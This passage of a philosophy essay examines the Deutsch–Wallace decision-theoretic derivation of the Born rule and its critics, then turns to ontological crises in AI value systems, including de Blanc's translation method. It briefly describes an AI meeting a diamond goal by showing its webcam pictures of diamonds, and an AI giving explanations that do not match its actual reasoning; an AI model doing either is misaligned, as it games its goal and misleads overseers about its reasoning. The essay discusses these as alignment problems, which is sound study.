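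This difference depends on counting the other branches as actual. Alastair, the reader who reported Elga's example, considered a version of the Everett view on which each person lives on only one branch, and "actual" refers to that branch alone, much as "here" refers to wherever the speaker is. If people care only about what is actual, a preference for variety across branches disappears. He acknowledged that it may be a strong assumption that people care only about what is actual. The would-be astronaut has little reason to accept it, because she can agree that the other career is not actual in this sense and still be glad that someone is living it.

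## Does rationality settle how to weigh the branches?

The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace accept only one of the three attitudes to the quantum coin. Deutsch argued in 1999 that a rational agent who believes in branching must choose whatever gives the highest average utility across branches, counting each branch by its Born weight. Wallace later turned the argument into a formal proof. If the proof settles what rationality requires, the would-be astronaut can't reasonably value a fair coin at 1.5.

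The agent in the proof is certain that the universe branches, and she knows the weights of the results. She has no probabilities to work with, because every result occurs. Deutsch therefore compared his conclusion to deriving an "ought" from an "is".

### The axioms

In Wallace's set-up, someone prepares a quantum system, measures it and hands out rewards that depend on the result. An act is this whole process, and a reward is anything the agent cares about, such as a career. Four axioms, which Wallace calls axioms of richness, concern the acts she can choose:

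- Reward availability: for any reward, she can choose an act that gives it to all of her future selves.
- Branching availability: she can split her branch into branches with any weights that add up to 1.
- Erasure: she can destroy every trace of how she came by a reward. Two future selves with the same reward but different pasts can then end up in exactly the same physical state.
- Problem continuity: if she can choose an act, she can also choose any act that differs from it only very slightly.

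Six axioms of rationality restrict her preferences:

- Ordering: she can rank all the acts, with ties allowed, and her ranking is transitive.
- Diachronic consistency: if each of her future selves would prefer one way of continuing to another, she already prefers the plan that continues that way.
- Microstate indifference: she doesn't care about microscopic details that make no difference to anything she can notice or control.
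- Branching indifference: she doesn't care whether a future self branches further, provided that the rewards stay the same.
- State supervenience: her preferences depend only on the physical state in which an act leaves her branch, however anyone describes the act.
- Solution continuity: if she prefers one act to another, a small enough change to either act doesn't alter this.

Wallace considers ordering and diachronic consistency part of what it is to act rationally. Carrying out a plan takes time, so someone whose later selves keep undoing her plans can't pursue anything. People are occasionally at odds with their later selves, as when a drinker asks a friend not to let him order a third glass of wine. But Everettian branching happens trillions of times a second, if it makes sense to count, and an agent who was at odds with her successors every time could not act.

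He defends branching indifference and the two continuity axioms on the grounds that physical agents cannot control how much branching goes on, or distinguish between acts that differ by an arbitrarily small amount.

### From symmetry to the Born rule

The proof begins with equal weights. Suppose a measurement has two results, "up" and "down", each with weight 0.5. Act A makes the agent an astronaut on "up" and a philosopher on "down", and act B does the reverse.

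1. After act A, each future self could erase the record of the result and keep only her career. By branching indifference she doesn't mind doing this, even if it causes more branching. By diachronic consistency, the original agent is then indifferent between A and A followed by erasure. The same holds for B.
2. After erasure, A and B lead to the same physical state, with an astronaut on one half of the weight and a philosopher on the other. By state supervenience, the agent is indifferent between A followed by erasure and B followed by erasure.
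3. By ordering, she is therefore indifferent between A and B.

If "up" had weight 0.36, the argument would fail at step 2. The astronaut would have weight 0.36 after act A and 0.64 after act B, so the two final states would differ.

Further branching extends the argument to unequal weights. Suppose act C leads to one astronaut branch with weight 2/3, and act D leads to two astronaut branches with weight 1/3 each. The astronaut on C's branch can make an extra measurement that splits it into two branches of weight 1/3. She doesn't mind doing so, and after erasure the outcome is the same as D's, so C and D are equally good. The same method works for any weights that are rational numbers.

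Deutsch had to extend his result to weights that are not fractions, such as 1/√2. *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) finds his proof of this step problematic, but argues that a hidden non-negativity assumption in his derivation guarantees the continuity it needs. Wallace's formal proof handles all weights at once by splitting the branches of both acts. Suppose "astronaut" has a total weight of 0.7 under each act, in branches of 0.5 and 0.2 under one and 0.3 and 0.4 under the other. If we split each of the 0.5 and 0.2 branches in the ratio 3:4, and each of the 0.3 and 0.4 branches in the ratio 5:2, both acts have four astronaut branches with the same four weights.

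It follows that two acts are equally good whenever they give the same total weight to every reward. Wallace then shows that the agent can't ignore any branch with a positive weight. If she could ignore a branch with weight 0.01, she could ignore every branch with that weight. A hundred such branches make up everything that happens to her, so she would have to be indifferent between all rewards. So giving more weight to a better reward always improves an act.

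The last step resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction, with weights in place of probabilities. Let being an astronaut have utility 1 and being a philosopher utility 0. Suppose the agent finds being a teacher on every branch as good as being an astronaut on branches with total weight 0.6 and a philosopher on the rest. Being a teacher then has utility 0.6. Consider an act that gives weight 0.2 to astronaut, 0.3 to philosopher and 0.5 to teacher. Diachronic consistency lets us replace the teacher branch with the mixture she finds equally good. The astronaut's total weight is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, which is also the weighted average of the three utilities. The continuity axioms ensure that every reward has a definite, finite utility and extend the result to acts with infinitely many rewards.

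### Where the rival rules fail

Critics have proposed many other rules for choosing in a branching universe, often just to show that the Born rule isn't compulsory. If Wallace's proof is valid, each of these rules must break at least one of its axioms, and he works out which.

| Rule | What the agent does | Axiom she breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Branch counting | gives every branch equal weight | branching indifference or diachronic consistency |
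| Fatness | multiplies each Born weight by her body mass on that branch | diachronic consistency |
| Fake state | uses the weights of a quantum state other than the real one | state supervenience |
| Context | lets the weight of a result depend on what else she measures | state supervenience |
| Equality | refuses to let one successor suffer for the others' benefit | continuity, or none if she only lowers the utility of suffering |
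| Variety | prefers a mixture of two rewards to either one | diachronic consistency, or none if the mixture changes the rewards |

Suppose a measurement makes an agent an astronaut on "up" and a philosopher on "down". If she counts branches, she gives the measurement a value of 1/2. If her "up" successor then makes an irrelevant second measurement, two of the three branches contain an astronaut, and the value rises to 2/3. The original agent therefore wants her successor to make the second measurement, but the successor doesn't care whether she makes it.

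The fatness rule comes from the philosopher David Albert, who jokingly suggested that a person should care more about branches on which she is fatter because there is more of her there. Someone who followed this rule would want her fortunate successors to gain weight and her unfortunate ones to lose it, although none of them cares about dieting. Wallace imagines her hiring minders to make them comply. The fake-state rule has a different fault: it can assign two values to one physical situation, as can the person who chose a career by the notation of quantum mechanics.

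The would-be astronaut follows a rule of variety, wanting one successor in each career. Wallace asks what stops the successor who became a philosopher from switching to the other career, since this would not harm her counterpart. If she would switch, she conflicts with the original agent, who wanted both careers represented. If she would rather stay, Wallace counts philosophy after the toss as a separate and better reward, so she is averaging over the branches after all.

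In his comment on *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics*, Alastair gives another reason, which he understands to be Wallace's. On this argument, a physically possible process must be able to satisfy a desire, and none could satisfy a wish for variety among branches. But anyone with a fair quantum coin can satisfy that wish by arranging for branches with half the Born weight to contain an astronaut and the other half a philosopher. The argument is a reasonable objection to wanting a particular number of branches, which no process can deliver, but the case against wanting variety has to come from diachronic consistency.

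### Must each successor care only about her own branch?

One answer to Wallace's question, which he doesn't consider, is that the successor who became a philosopher may stay one because she, too, wants both lives to exist. If she learned that her counterpart had failed to become an astronaut, she might well switch. She and the original agent want the same thing throughout, so neither has reason to coerce the other.

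Wallace's framework excludes this woman for another reason. Its condition of state supervenience allows a successor's preferences to depend only on the physical state of her own branch. Two philosophers in exactly the same state must therefore have the same preferences, even if only one has an astronaut counterpart. Wallace briefly defends the condition by arguing that a difference between acts is irrelevant if it lies only in how they would affect quantum states that are not actual. But the astronaut's branch is as actual as the philosopher's, so this is no reason to disregard it. Someone who ranks whole arrangements, as Price thinks she may, can reject the condition without caring about anything unreal.

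Counting "philosopher with an astronaut counterpart" as a separate reward doesn't help Wallace much either. Reward availability requires that an agent be able to give any reward to all of her successors, but if they are all philosophers, none has an astronaut counterpart. Savage's constant acts face the same problem. The agent could give every successor a false memory of having tossed the coin, but she wants the other life to exist, and a false memory wouldn't create it.

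Combining the quantum coin with the distant digit of π shows how much depends on the restriction. The lover of equality's utility for astronaut weight w was w + (−1) × w(1 − w) = w². Since w² rises with w, she ranks every arrangement of the two careers as the Born rule does, and only her gambles on the digit show that she isn't averaging. Suppose an agent tosses a fair quantum coin, and each successor then bets on the digit, becoming an astronaut if she wins and a philosopher if she loses.

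| Plan | Digit is even | Digit is odd |
|---|---|---|
| Both successors bet on "even" | astronaut on both branches | philosopher on both branches |
| Heads bets on "even", tails on "odd" | astronaut on heads, philosopher on tails | philosopher on heads, astronaut on tails |

If both successors bet on "even", the plan is worth 0.5, because it gives equal chances of utility 1 and utility 0. If they bet differently, exactly one of them will become an astronaut, so the plan is worth whatever the agent thinks a fair coin is worth. If the successor on tails cares only about her own branch, she is indifferent between the bets, because either one gives her a 50% chance of becoming an astronaut. If diachronic consistency also applies to bets on π, the original agent must then be indifferent between the plans, so a fair coin must be worth 0.5. This rules out both the lover of equality, who values the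 coin at 0.25, and the lover of variety.

But a successor who cares about both branches isn't indifferent between the bets. The lover of variety wants to bet against her counterpart, and the lover of equality wants to make the same bet. Each agrees with her earlier self about this. So consistency over time requires averaging only if each successor must care about her own branch alone, and Wallace's arguments about the practical limits of agents give no reason to think that she must.

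### Caring how a result came about

In a post, Schwarz raises a different objection, that people may care how they came to receive a reward. Two measurements could both pay 10 euros even though one produces more carbon dioxide or kills the agent's family. A version of the proof from 2003 treated all processes with the same payoff as equally good.

Alastair replied that we should count every lasting effect as part of the payoff, including the carbon dioxide and the deaths. The agent would then ignore only events that leave no trace. On this reading, a game that kills her family, tosses a coin, restores everyone to perfect health and erases all memory of the killing is exactly as good as just tossing the coin.

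Many people would reject that conclusion, since a person can want her family not to die even if nobody would ever know. Wallace's later proof can use a weaker assumption, which concerns an agent who plays a quick series of games and spends her winnings afterwards. He argues that caring about the steps within that short period is like caring about the number of branches, because branching is continuous and the physics doesn't divide it into separate events. This is plausible when the agent erases the record of a spin measurement, but it hardly applies when one of the steps is killing someone.

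Schwarz's objection therefore counts somewhat against Wallace's axioms as general principles, but it does little to help the would-be astronaut, who doesn't care whether "up" or "down" made her a philosopher and would happily erase the record. She needs Schwarz's other objection, that a bet's present value may depend on more than what her successors will receive on their own branches.

### Are the axioms requirements of rationality?

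Lina Jansson argued in 2016 that we can't defend state supervenience as a requirement on agents in a branching universe unless we already use the notion of probability. If so, Wallace's proof assumes part of what it is meant to establish. Mandolesi (2018), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, discusses a similar circularity at an earlier stage. Wallace needs decoherence to divide the quantum state into branches on which agents can live and make bets. Decoherence leaves some interference between branches, which physicists neglect because its weight is tiny. Mandolesi argues that without the Born rule, we can't be sure the resulting branches would be well enough behaved.

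In a companion paper, Mandolesi had already checked Wallace's mathematics and found it mostly correct, with errors that seemed fixable. His main complaint is that Wallace doesn't define "macrostate" and "reward" in enough detail, and seems to rely on incompatible readings of them to justify different axioms. In the would-be astronaut's case, for example, a broad reading of "reward" makes her preference an average, but only a narrow reading satisfies reward availability. Mandolesi concludes that the axioms are not reasonable enough for rationality to require them.

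The physicist Adrian Kent went further in 2010, describing imaginary branching universes in which every branch has a weight but the weights don't affect what anyone should do. He also argued that a mathematically precise decision theory doesn't fit branches that are only roughly defined, and that some coherent strategies violate Wallace's axioms. Wallace admits that his model is more precise than the physics, and he treats branching indifference partly as a ban on strategies that exploit this artificial precision.

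Alastair Wilson offered another defence of branching indifference in 2013. He treats Everettian branches as possible worlds, or alternative ways for things to be, so a person lives on only one of them. An extra measurement then doesn't give her more future selves, but only divides the ways her single future might go more finely, and she has no reason to care how finely they are divided. The defence is attractive if one accepts this picture. But the picture also makes the philosopher's astronaut counterpart merely possible from her point of view, so she could reject the defence for the same reason she rejected the proposal to call only one's own branch actual.

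Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, ask why anyone should be rational in Wallace's sense. The usual answer is that rational people are more likely to succeed, but we can't give that answer until we know what "likely" means in a branching universe. On some branches, people violate every principle of good sense and prosper. Adlam and Barandes call them Costanza agents, after the *Seinfeld* character who succeeds by doing the opposite of what his instincts suggest. The agent can't dismiss these people as improbable without assuming the Born rule. She also can't argue that a bookmaker is certain to exploit anyone who disobeys the rule, because on some branches the bookmaker inexplicably fails to.

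Wallace has a partial answer. He defends ordering and diachronic consistency without appealing to success, by arguing that agents who lack them can't form and carry out plans at all. He also denies that a strategy is irrational because it misleads some of the people who follow it. Suppose the British government says it puts one person in ten million under surveillance at random, while critics say it watches tens of thousands. Anyone who learns she is being watched should conclude that the government is lying, even though five or six people will conclude this mistakenly if it is telling the truth. The example is persuasive for someone who already agrees to discount the few unlucky people, but Adlam and Barandes want a reason to discount branches by their Born weight.

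Adlam and Barandes think a probability needs something to select one of the alternatives. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, the fraction is 0.43, but this isn't the probability of anything until someone draws a marble. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) accepts that the weights of coexisting branches are not probabilities by themselves, and adds an axiom that they are. It denies that probability requires that only one of the alternatives become actual. It also points out that having a single outcome is compatible with any probability law, so collapse theories have to postulate the Born rule as well. Adlam and Barandes reject such an axiom because branches are not among the theory's basic ingredients. They compare adding one to working out from chemistry that tables and chairs exist, and then adding a law that they are yellow.

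If we postulated that the weights are probabilities, we would not need Deutsch and Wallace's proof to explain experimental results. But the postulate would not settle what the would-be astronaut may rationally want. She could accept a probability of one half for each career and still value the coin because both lives will exist.

Other researchers want to keep the decision-theoretic approach but weaken its assumptions. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) derives the Born rule as a special case from postulates it describes as less invasive. In less restricted cases, its framework allows probabilities that are imprecise or only partly specified.

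### A new case for counting branches

Wallace's example of the second measurement shows that recounting the branches every time they split leads to inconsistency. Khawaja proposes avoiding this by counting them when the agent observes the result. Suppose she measures an electron's spin with her eyes closed, and a second measurement follows only if the first gives "up". If she looks before the second measurement, there are two branches, and under this rule her credence in "up" should be 1/2. If she looks after it, there are three branches, two of them with "up", and her credence should be 2/3.

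Khawaja defends the rule on grounds of accuracy. In the three-branch case, let x be the agent's credence in "up". Her error is 1 − x on each "up" branch and x on the "down" branch. The squared errors on the three branches add up to 2(1 − x)² + x², which is smallest at x = 2/3. A follower of the Born rule would multiply each squared error by the weight of its branch before adding. Khawaja sees no good reason for this weighting, because a successor with a low weight is just as mistaken as one with a high weight. The agent knows what will happen on every branch, so she can work out which policy is best overall. Khawaja thinks the agent shouldn't give up that policy to satisfy an axiom such as branching indifference.

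This needs branches that we can count, at least roughly. In *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, Wallace (2026) still denies that there is even an approximate fact about their number. He adds that describing the state more finely can substantially change even the ratio of "up" to "down" branches. Khawaja responds to vagueness by considering every acceptable way of counting, which would give the agent a range of credences. But if Wallace is right about the ratios, that range could be too wide to guide any decision.

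Khawaja objects that Saunders's method of counting branches of equal amplitude ignores the branches that decoherence produces. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) adds that the equal-amplitude rule follows neither from Saunders's view of probability as frequency nor from the core postulates of quantum mechanics.

The dispute between Khawaja and Wallace over which weights belong in the average matters little to the would-be astronaut, because she doesn't value the mixture by averaging the two careers.

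### What the theorem would leave open

Suppose that Wallace's axioms are requirements of rationality after all, and that the two careers are the only rewards. The would-be astronaut must then lower the coin's value in her branching column from 1.5 to 0.5, its value in a single history. This makes being an astronaut twice as good as the coin under both theories, so it is the better choice at every credence and every scale factor. Iris and Vera should therefore both become astronauts.

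The theorem still allows rational preferences to depend on whether the universe branches. It restricts how an agent combines the values of different branches, but not what those values are. Wallace's axioms apply to someone who already believes in branching, and they don't cover what she would want in a single history. In his reply to Price, Wallace says that agents may revise their utilities when they recognise the ethical consequences of the Everett interpretation.

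Clara, who wants to be a philosopher if the universe branches and an astronaut if it doesn't, can therefore satisfy every axiom. In a branching universe, she gives utility 1 to being a philosopher on every branch, 0 to being an astronaut on every branch, and 0.5 to a fair coin. Let her credence in branching be 0.3:

| Option | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Astronaut | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 |
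| Philosopher | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 |
| Quantum coin | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.8 |

Her choice still depends on the physics and on her scale factor, which the theorem doesn't determine. The theorem doesn't determine the constant b either, so she may hope or fear that the universe branches.

However, tossing a coin is never better than choosing the better career outright. If a coin gives "astronaut" a weight of w, its expected utility for Clara is 0.7w + 0.3k(1 − w). This is linear in w, so either w = 0 or w = 1 is at least as good as any value in between. Under the theorem, then, an agent who cares only about which career she has on each branch never needs a quantum coin. Iris, who was free to value variety, did best with a coin that favoured "astronaut" by three to one.

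The theorem would also make Clara's utilities easier to measure. If she must average by Born weight, we no longer need gambles on the digit of π. We can ask her what total weight the philosophy branches would have, with astronautics on the rest, if the mix were as good to her as teaching on every branch.

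## What happens when the new theory lacks the things the old preferences were about?

Clara knows how good each career would be to her in a branching universe, so she has a column of utilities to join to the one for a single history. An agent whose preferences are stated in terms of things that the new theory doesn't contain has no ranking of outcomes under that theory, so it has no second column for a scale factor to multiply. Nora, by contrast, always has a ranking, although it changes when she learns the physics.

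De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states that exist according to a theory. In his example, programmers teach an agent classical physics and give it the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on how fast atoms move, so the programmers can write the goal as a formula about atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not fundamental. Its new model may contain no atoms, in which case the formula no longer applies to anything.

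Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Quantum AGI*, list several classical assumptions that fail in quantum mechanics, including that objects have definite properties at all times and that each remains a distinct individual. A quantum system may have no definite value for a property until someone measures it, and nobody can tell two identical particles apart. Which of these assumptions fail depends on the interpretation, because particles in Bohmian mechanics always have definite positions.

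Physicists found a quantum replacement for temperature, based on how quickly the number of available states grows with energy. For an ordinary gas at room temperature, it agrees with the old formula, which is based on the motion of particles. Near absolute zero the two disagree, because quantum particles keep some motion even in their lowest-energy state. An agent that still measured temperature by motion would conclude that liquid helium never gets as cold as a thermometer shows.

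The agent keeps the same sensors whatever theory it adopts, so the programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal as a thermometer reading. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the programmers want the region itself to have the right temperature, and a reading is only evidence that it does. *Ontology identification*, an article on the same problem, considers an AI built to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. If its goal were to see diamonds through a webcam, it could meet that goal by showing the webcam pictures of diamonds.

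### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc models an ontology as a system with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the system moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. The new state depends on the action and the previous state, while the reading depends only on the new state. Chance can play a part in both. Two kinds of table then describe the ontology completely:

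- For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other.
- A table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

The agent starts with a utility for each state of an old ontology, which has tables T₀ˣ and A₀. It then comes to believe that a new ontology, with tables T₁ˣ and A₁, is more accurate. Both ontologies have the same actions and possible readings.

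De Blanc looks for a map φ that translates new states into old ones. The translation can be uncertain, so φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The new state's utility is the expected value of the old utility function under that distribution.

He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two ontologies, not on the names of their states. If the ontologies differ only in those names, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly the same, it should nearly do so. He therefore introduces a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, although it need not exactly reverse φ. He chooses the two maps together so that each ontology can simulate the other as accurately as possible:

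1. Take a new state and translate it into the old ontology with φ.
2. Use the old ontology to predict the effect of an action.
3. Translate the result back with φ⁻¹, and compare it with what the new ontology predicts directly.

He makes this comparison for every state and action, then repeats it starting from the old ontology. He also compares the sensor readings expected in each state with those expected in its translation.

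De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let p be the probability of a result according to the direct prediction, and q its probability after the detour through the other ontology. The divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all results. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree, and infinite if the detour rules out something that can happen. If D is the total divergence over all starting states, the quantity to minimise is

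sum over x of D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + sum over x of D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where each product works from right to left, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ means "translate, act, translate back".

### Four squares that turn out to be five

De Blanc tests the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that square has utility 1 and the others 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

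De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by small changes. It found several solutions that no small change could improve. The best φ after ten runs was as follows:

| New square | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
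| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent should therefore walk to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. De Blanc thinks one could just about defend stopping one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

To see how the score works, suppose the agent moves right from the left end. In the new ontology, it is certain to land in new square 2. The detour leads to old square 2, which φ⁻¹ translates as new square 2 with probability 0.715, the middle square with probability 0.270 and the left end with probability 0.014. Since new square 2 is the correct result, the divergence is log(1/0.715), or about 0.34.

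De Blanc observes that translating a state and then translating it back nearly recovers the original. This is true at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle. An agent in the middle square returns to it with probability 0.276, and each neighbouring square is a more likely result (0.360 for the left and 0.355 for the right). The corridor is an easy test because the goal is at an end, which the agent can recognise by sight.

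He calls the method ad hoc and hopes that others will improve on it. It works only for finite-state models, not continuous ones, and large models require too much computation. It also doesn't handle time steps of different lengths or changes to the agent's sensors and motors. A realistic quantum model of a region of space would be enormous and usually continuous, so the method can't yet help the agent that looks after a temperature.

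### When two maps fit equally well

Suppose instead that the corridor agent had assigned utility 1 to standing on the second of the four squares, 0.5 to standing at the left end, and 0 to standing on either of the other two. It now knows that there are five squares, and it has enough power left to reach either the left end or the middle.

| Translation of the middle square | Utility of the middle | Utility of the left end | Choice |
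|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 2 | 1 | 0.5 | middle |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0.5 | left end |
| De Blanc's best map | 0.503 | 0.5 | middle |

The maps in the first two rows translate the other squares exactly as de Blanc's does. The two maps are mirror images of each other, and both corridors are symmetrical, so his criterion gives them the same score. Exploring the corridor further wouldn't help the agent choose between them, because it already knows everything about the five squares. The middle square is two steps from the right end, as old square 2 was, and two steps from the left end, as old square 3 was. Which resemblance matters depends on why the agent liked the second square, and neither ontology contains that information.

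De Blanc's best map averages over the possible answers, which is also a choice. It values the middle square as if it were a gamble between a very good square and a bad one, although the agent knows exactly where it would be standing. The result also depends on a margin of 0.003. The mirror image of de Blanc's map has the same score but gives the middle square a utility of 0.496, which would send the agent to the left end. *Ontology identification* recommends that an AI ask its programmers about such ambiguities instead of averaging over them. But the AI also needs a definition of "programmer", and if that definition mentions carbon atoms, an AI with a quantum ontology may be unable to identify any programmers.

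The diamond-making AI faces a similar choice. Suppose its programmers knew about atoms but not nuclei, and defined diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. After the discovery of nuclear physics, the AI has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as carbon-12, the most common kind, but it has two more neutrons and is radioactive.

We can state this choice exactly with a definition from *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). In that paper, an ontology describes each possible course of events by a list of numbers, one for each feature, and a linear ontology translation is a linear function that turns one ontology's list into another's. Suppose the AI's old list contains the number of carbon atoms, and its new list contains both the total number of carbon atoms and the number of stable ones. If all the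 carbon the AI has handled so far was stable, both new numbers match the old one for that carbon, and so does any weighted average of the two.

Suppose the AI must now choose between making a tiny diamond of 100 carbon atoms, half of them carbon-14, and one of 60 stable carbon atoms. The first diamond is better if all carbon counts, by 100 to 60, and the second is better if only stable carbon counts, by 60 to 50. If the AI uses a weighted average of the two counts, the first is better when the count of all carbon has a weight above 0.2, but nothing in the AI's past determines that weight.

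*Ontology identification* compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees. Once we describe people in terms of their brain regions and mental abilities, we find that chimpanzees have some of these and lack others. Any new definition of "person" in those terms will either include or exclude chimpanzees, and so decide a moral question.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) describes concepts that split into two meanings in this way even without new physics. Developers might train an AI to value transparency, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. If the AI later becomes able to give clear explanations that don't match its actual reasoning, "transparency" could mean either clarity or faithfulness. The original training doesn't determine which, because it didn't distinguish them.

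*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a puzzle about programs that might learn to translate by using human answers to purely factual questions. If translation requires understanding our values, and the answers contained no such understanding, where did the program get it? One reply is that it comes from assuming there is a correct boundary to find. In the corridor example, that assumption is false unless the agent's original preference already had a reason behind it.

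### What translation leaves out

A translated utility function can only contain preferences the agent already had. Suppose the would-be astronaut had never thought about branching and had only her one-history column. Under de Blanc's idea, she would translate each branching universe into a gamble over single histories. If the translation must preserve the probabilities of what she will observe, the quantum coin becomes an even chance of either career, with utility 0.5.

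No other map could raise the coin's utility to 1.5, because the utility of a new state is always an average of old utilities and can't exceed the highest of them. Any two branching universes with the same translation also have the same utility, even if they differ in ways she would care about. If she wants variety across branches, she has to add that as a new preference.

The translation also fixes how utilities compare across theories, regardless of her own view. Being an astronaut on every branch translates as being an astronaut, so it has utility 1, and being a philosopher on every branch likewise has utility 0. This sets the scale factor k to 1 and the constant b to 0. She may think much more is at stake if the universe branches, but a map between states cannot represent that judgement.

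### Valuing by the old theory and predicting by the new

An agent could keep its old ontology for deciding what is good and use the new one only to predict what will happen. Wei Dai suggests in *Ontological crisis in humans* that people do this. He imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house and models the world as everyday objects. When a prankster replaces its world model with particle physics, the robot crashes because its utility function takes coins as input and the new model supplies particles. People don't break down this way. We divide the world into ourselves, other people and mere matter, and use physics formulas when we need a better prediction, so we have never had to decide exactly which movements of particles are pains.

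This works as long as we can translate the new theory's predictions into the old categories. For example, we can look at a body and count one person. Dai doubts that the method would work in a future where someone had a huge number of copies or where minds merged. An agent who believes in branching already has this problem, since she has many successors and her old category of "myself" allowed for only one. She needs a translation after all, at least for that category.

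*Ontology identification* describes a stricter version, an AI that considers only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it concludes that they come from a gigantic computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer. It behaves exactly like an agent that cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon and ignores every universe without fundamental carbon.

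### Preferring high-level things

Programmers could instead state the goal in higher-level terms that don't depend on a particular physics. People who want a warm room seldom care what heat consists of. Abram Demski recommends something similar in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, where he rejects the view that a utility function must assign numbers to complete physical configurations of the universe. In Jeffrey's framework, a proposition such as "the room is warm" can have a utility even if the agent has no list of the physical states that would make it true.

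The agent must still recognise warmth when it describes the world in quantum terms. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when we can be sure that a concept will carry over. They consider two theories that make the same predictions about two parts of the world. Each theory explains the connection between the parts by a hidden variable, and the old theory's variable is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

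- Mediation: once we know the variable, learning about one part tells us nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: we can work out the variable from either part alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. We can measure it in any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the motion in one portion from the detailed motion in a distant one.

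If a concept is a natural latent, we can work out its value from any hidden variable that another theory uses to explain the whole connection between two parts of a system. For example, each part alone contains the information about temperature, so any variable that accounts for everything the parts share has to include it. No other concept has this guarantee, because a rival theory could use one of the parts as its hidden variable, and the old concept would then carry over only if we could work it out from that part.

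The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The same side will almost always come up more often in both batches, and Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the bias determines which side to within about 0.12 bits, where a fair toss has one bit of uncertainty.

So the agent that looks after a temperature can expect its goal to carry over in ordinary gases. But many distributions have no natural latent, and the proof applies only if both theories divide the world into the same two parts. The proof also covers only what a concept refers to, not how much the agent should care about it. On each branch, you could learn the would-be astronaut's career from almost any week of her life, so "my career" is a good candidate for a concept that carries over. She can use it to identify her career on each branch, but not to decide how good it is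 to be an astronaut on some branches and a philosopher on others.

### Learning from past choices

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has suggested that the agent infer its new preferences from its own past behaviour. He imagines a diamond collector that believes something like ancient Greek science and then learns quantum physics. It could look for the utility function that would explain what it has done so far if it had understood quantum physics all along. It would then at least keep behaving as before in familiar circumstances.

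The agent's past choices are hard to interpret because she made them under her old beliefs. Suppose that before she had heard of branching, the would-be astronaut chose an even chance of the two careers over a job she valued at 0.4, but chose a job she valued at 0.6 over that same chance. If the universe branches and the chance was a quantum one, her choices seem to show that she values the mixture at about 0.5. But she thought she was taking a risk, not arranging for two lives to exist. To know whether her choices are evidence of how she values mixtures, we need to know how her old idea of a risk corresponds to a set of branches, which is the translation we were looking for.

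### Rescuing the utility function

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. Suppose people valued heat for its own sake, and then learned that it is the disordered motion of particles. Physics alone wouldn't justify despair that there is no real heat. That reaction also requires the value judgement that only fundamental heat is worth having, which we can reject. A useful test is to ask what we would value if we had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had suggested that we should be upset about it.

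He admits that consistency doesn't require this. Someone who stopped caring about warmth would be as consistent as someone who came to care about moving particles. He is appealing to people who are still confused about what to value and would probably rather not end up valuing nothing. De Blanc's agent has only a formula that no longer applies, with no such mixed feelings to appeal to.

The default also doesn't specify what to value when X corresponds to more than one thing. In Yudkowsky's example, people had valued both the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chilli peppers as "warmth", but the two turn out to be physically different. People could go on valuing both or change their minds about one.

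If a preference grew out of a false theory, Yudkowsky suggests going back to the feeling that came before the theory. Someone who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that caloric made warmth good, can return to her love of warmth instead of searching for the closest thing to caloric, such as electricity. But he leaves open which explicit beliefs about value to keep and which to abandon, and lists several reasonable rules that would give different answers.

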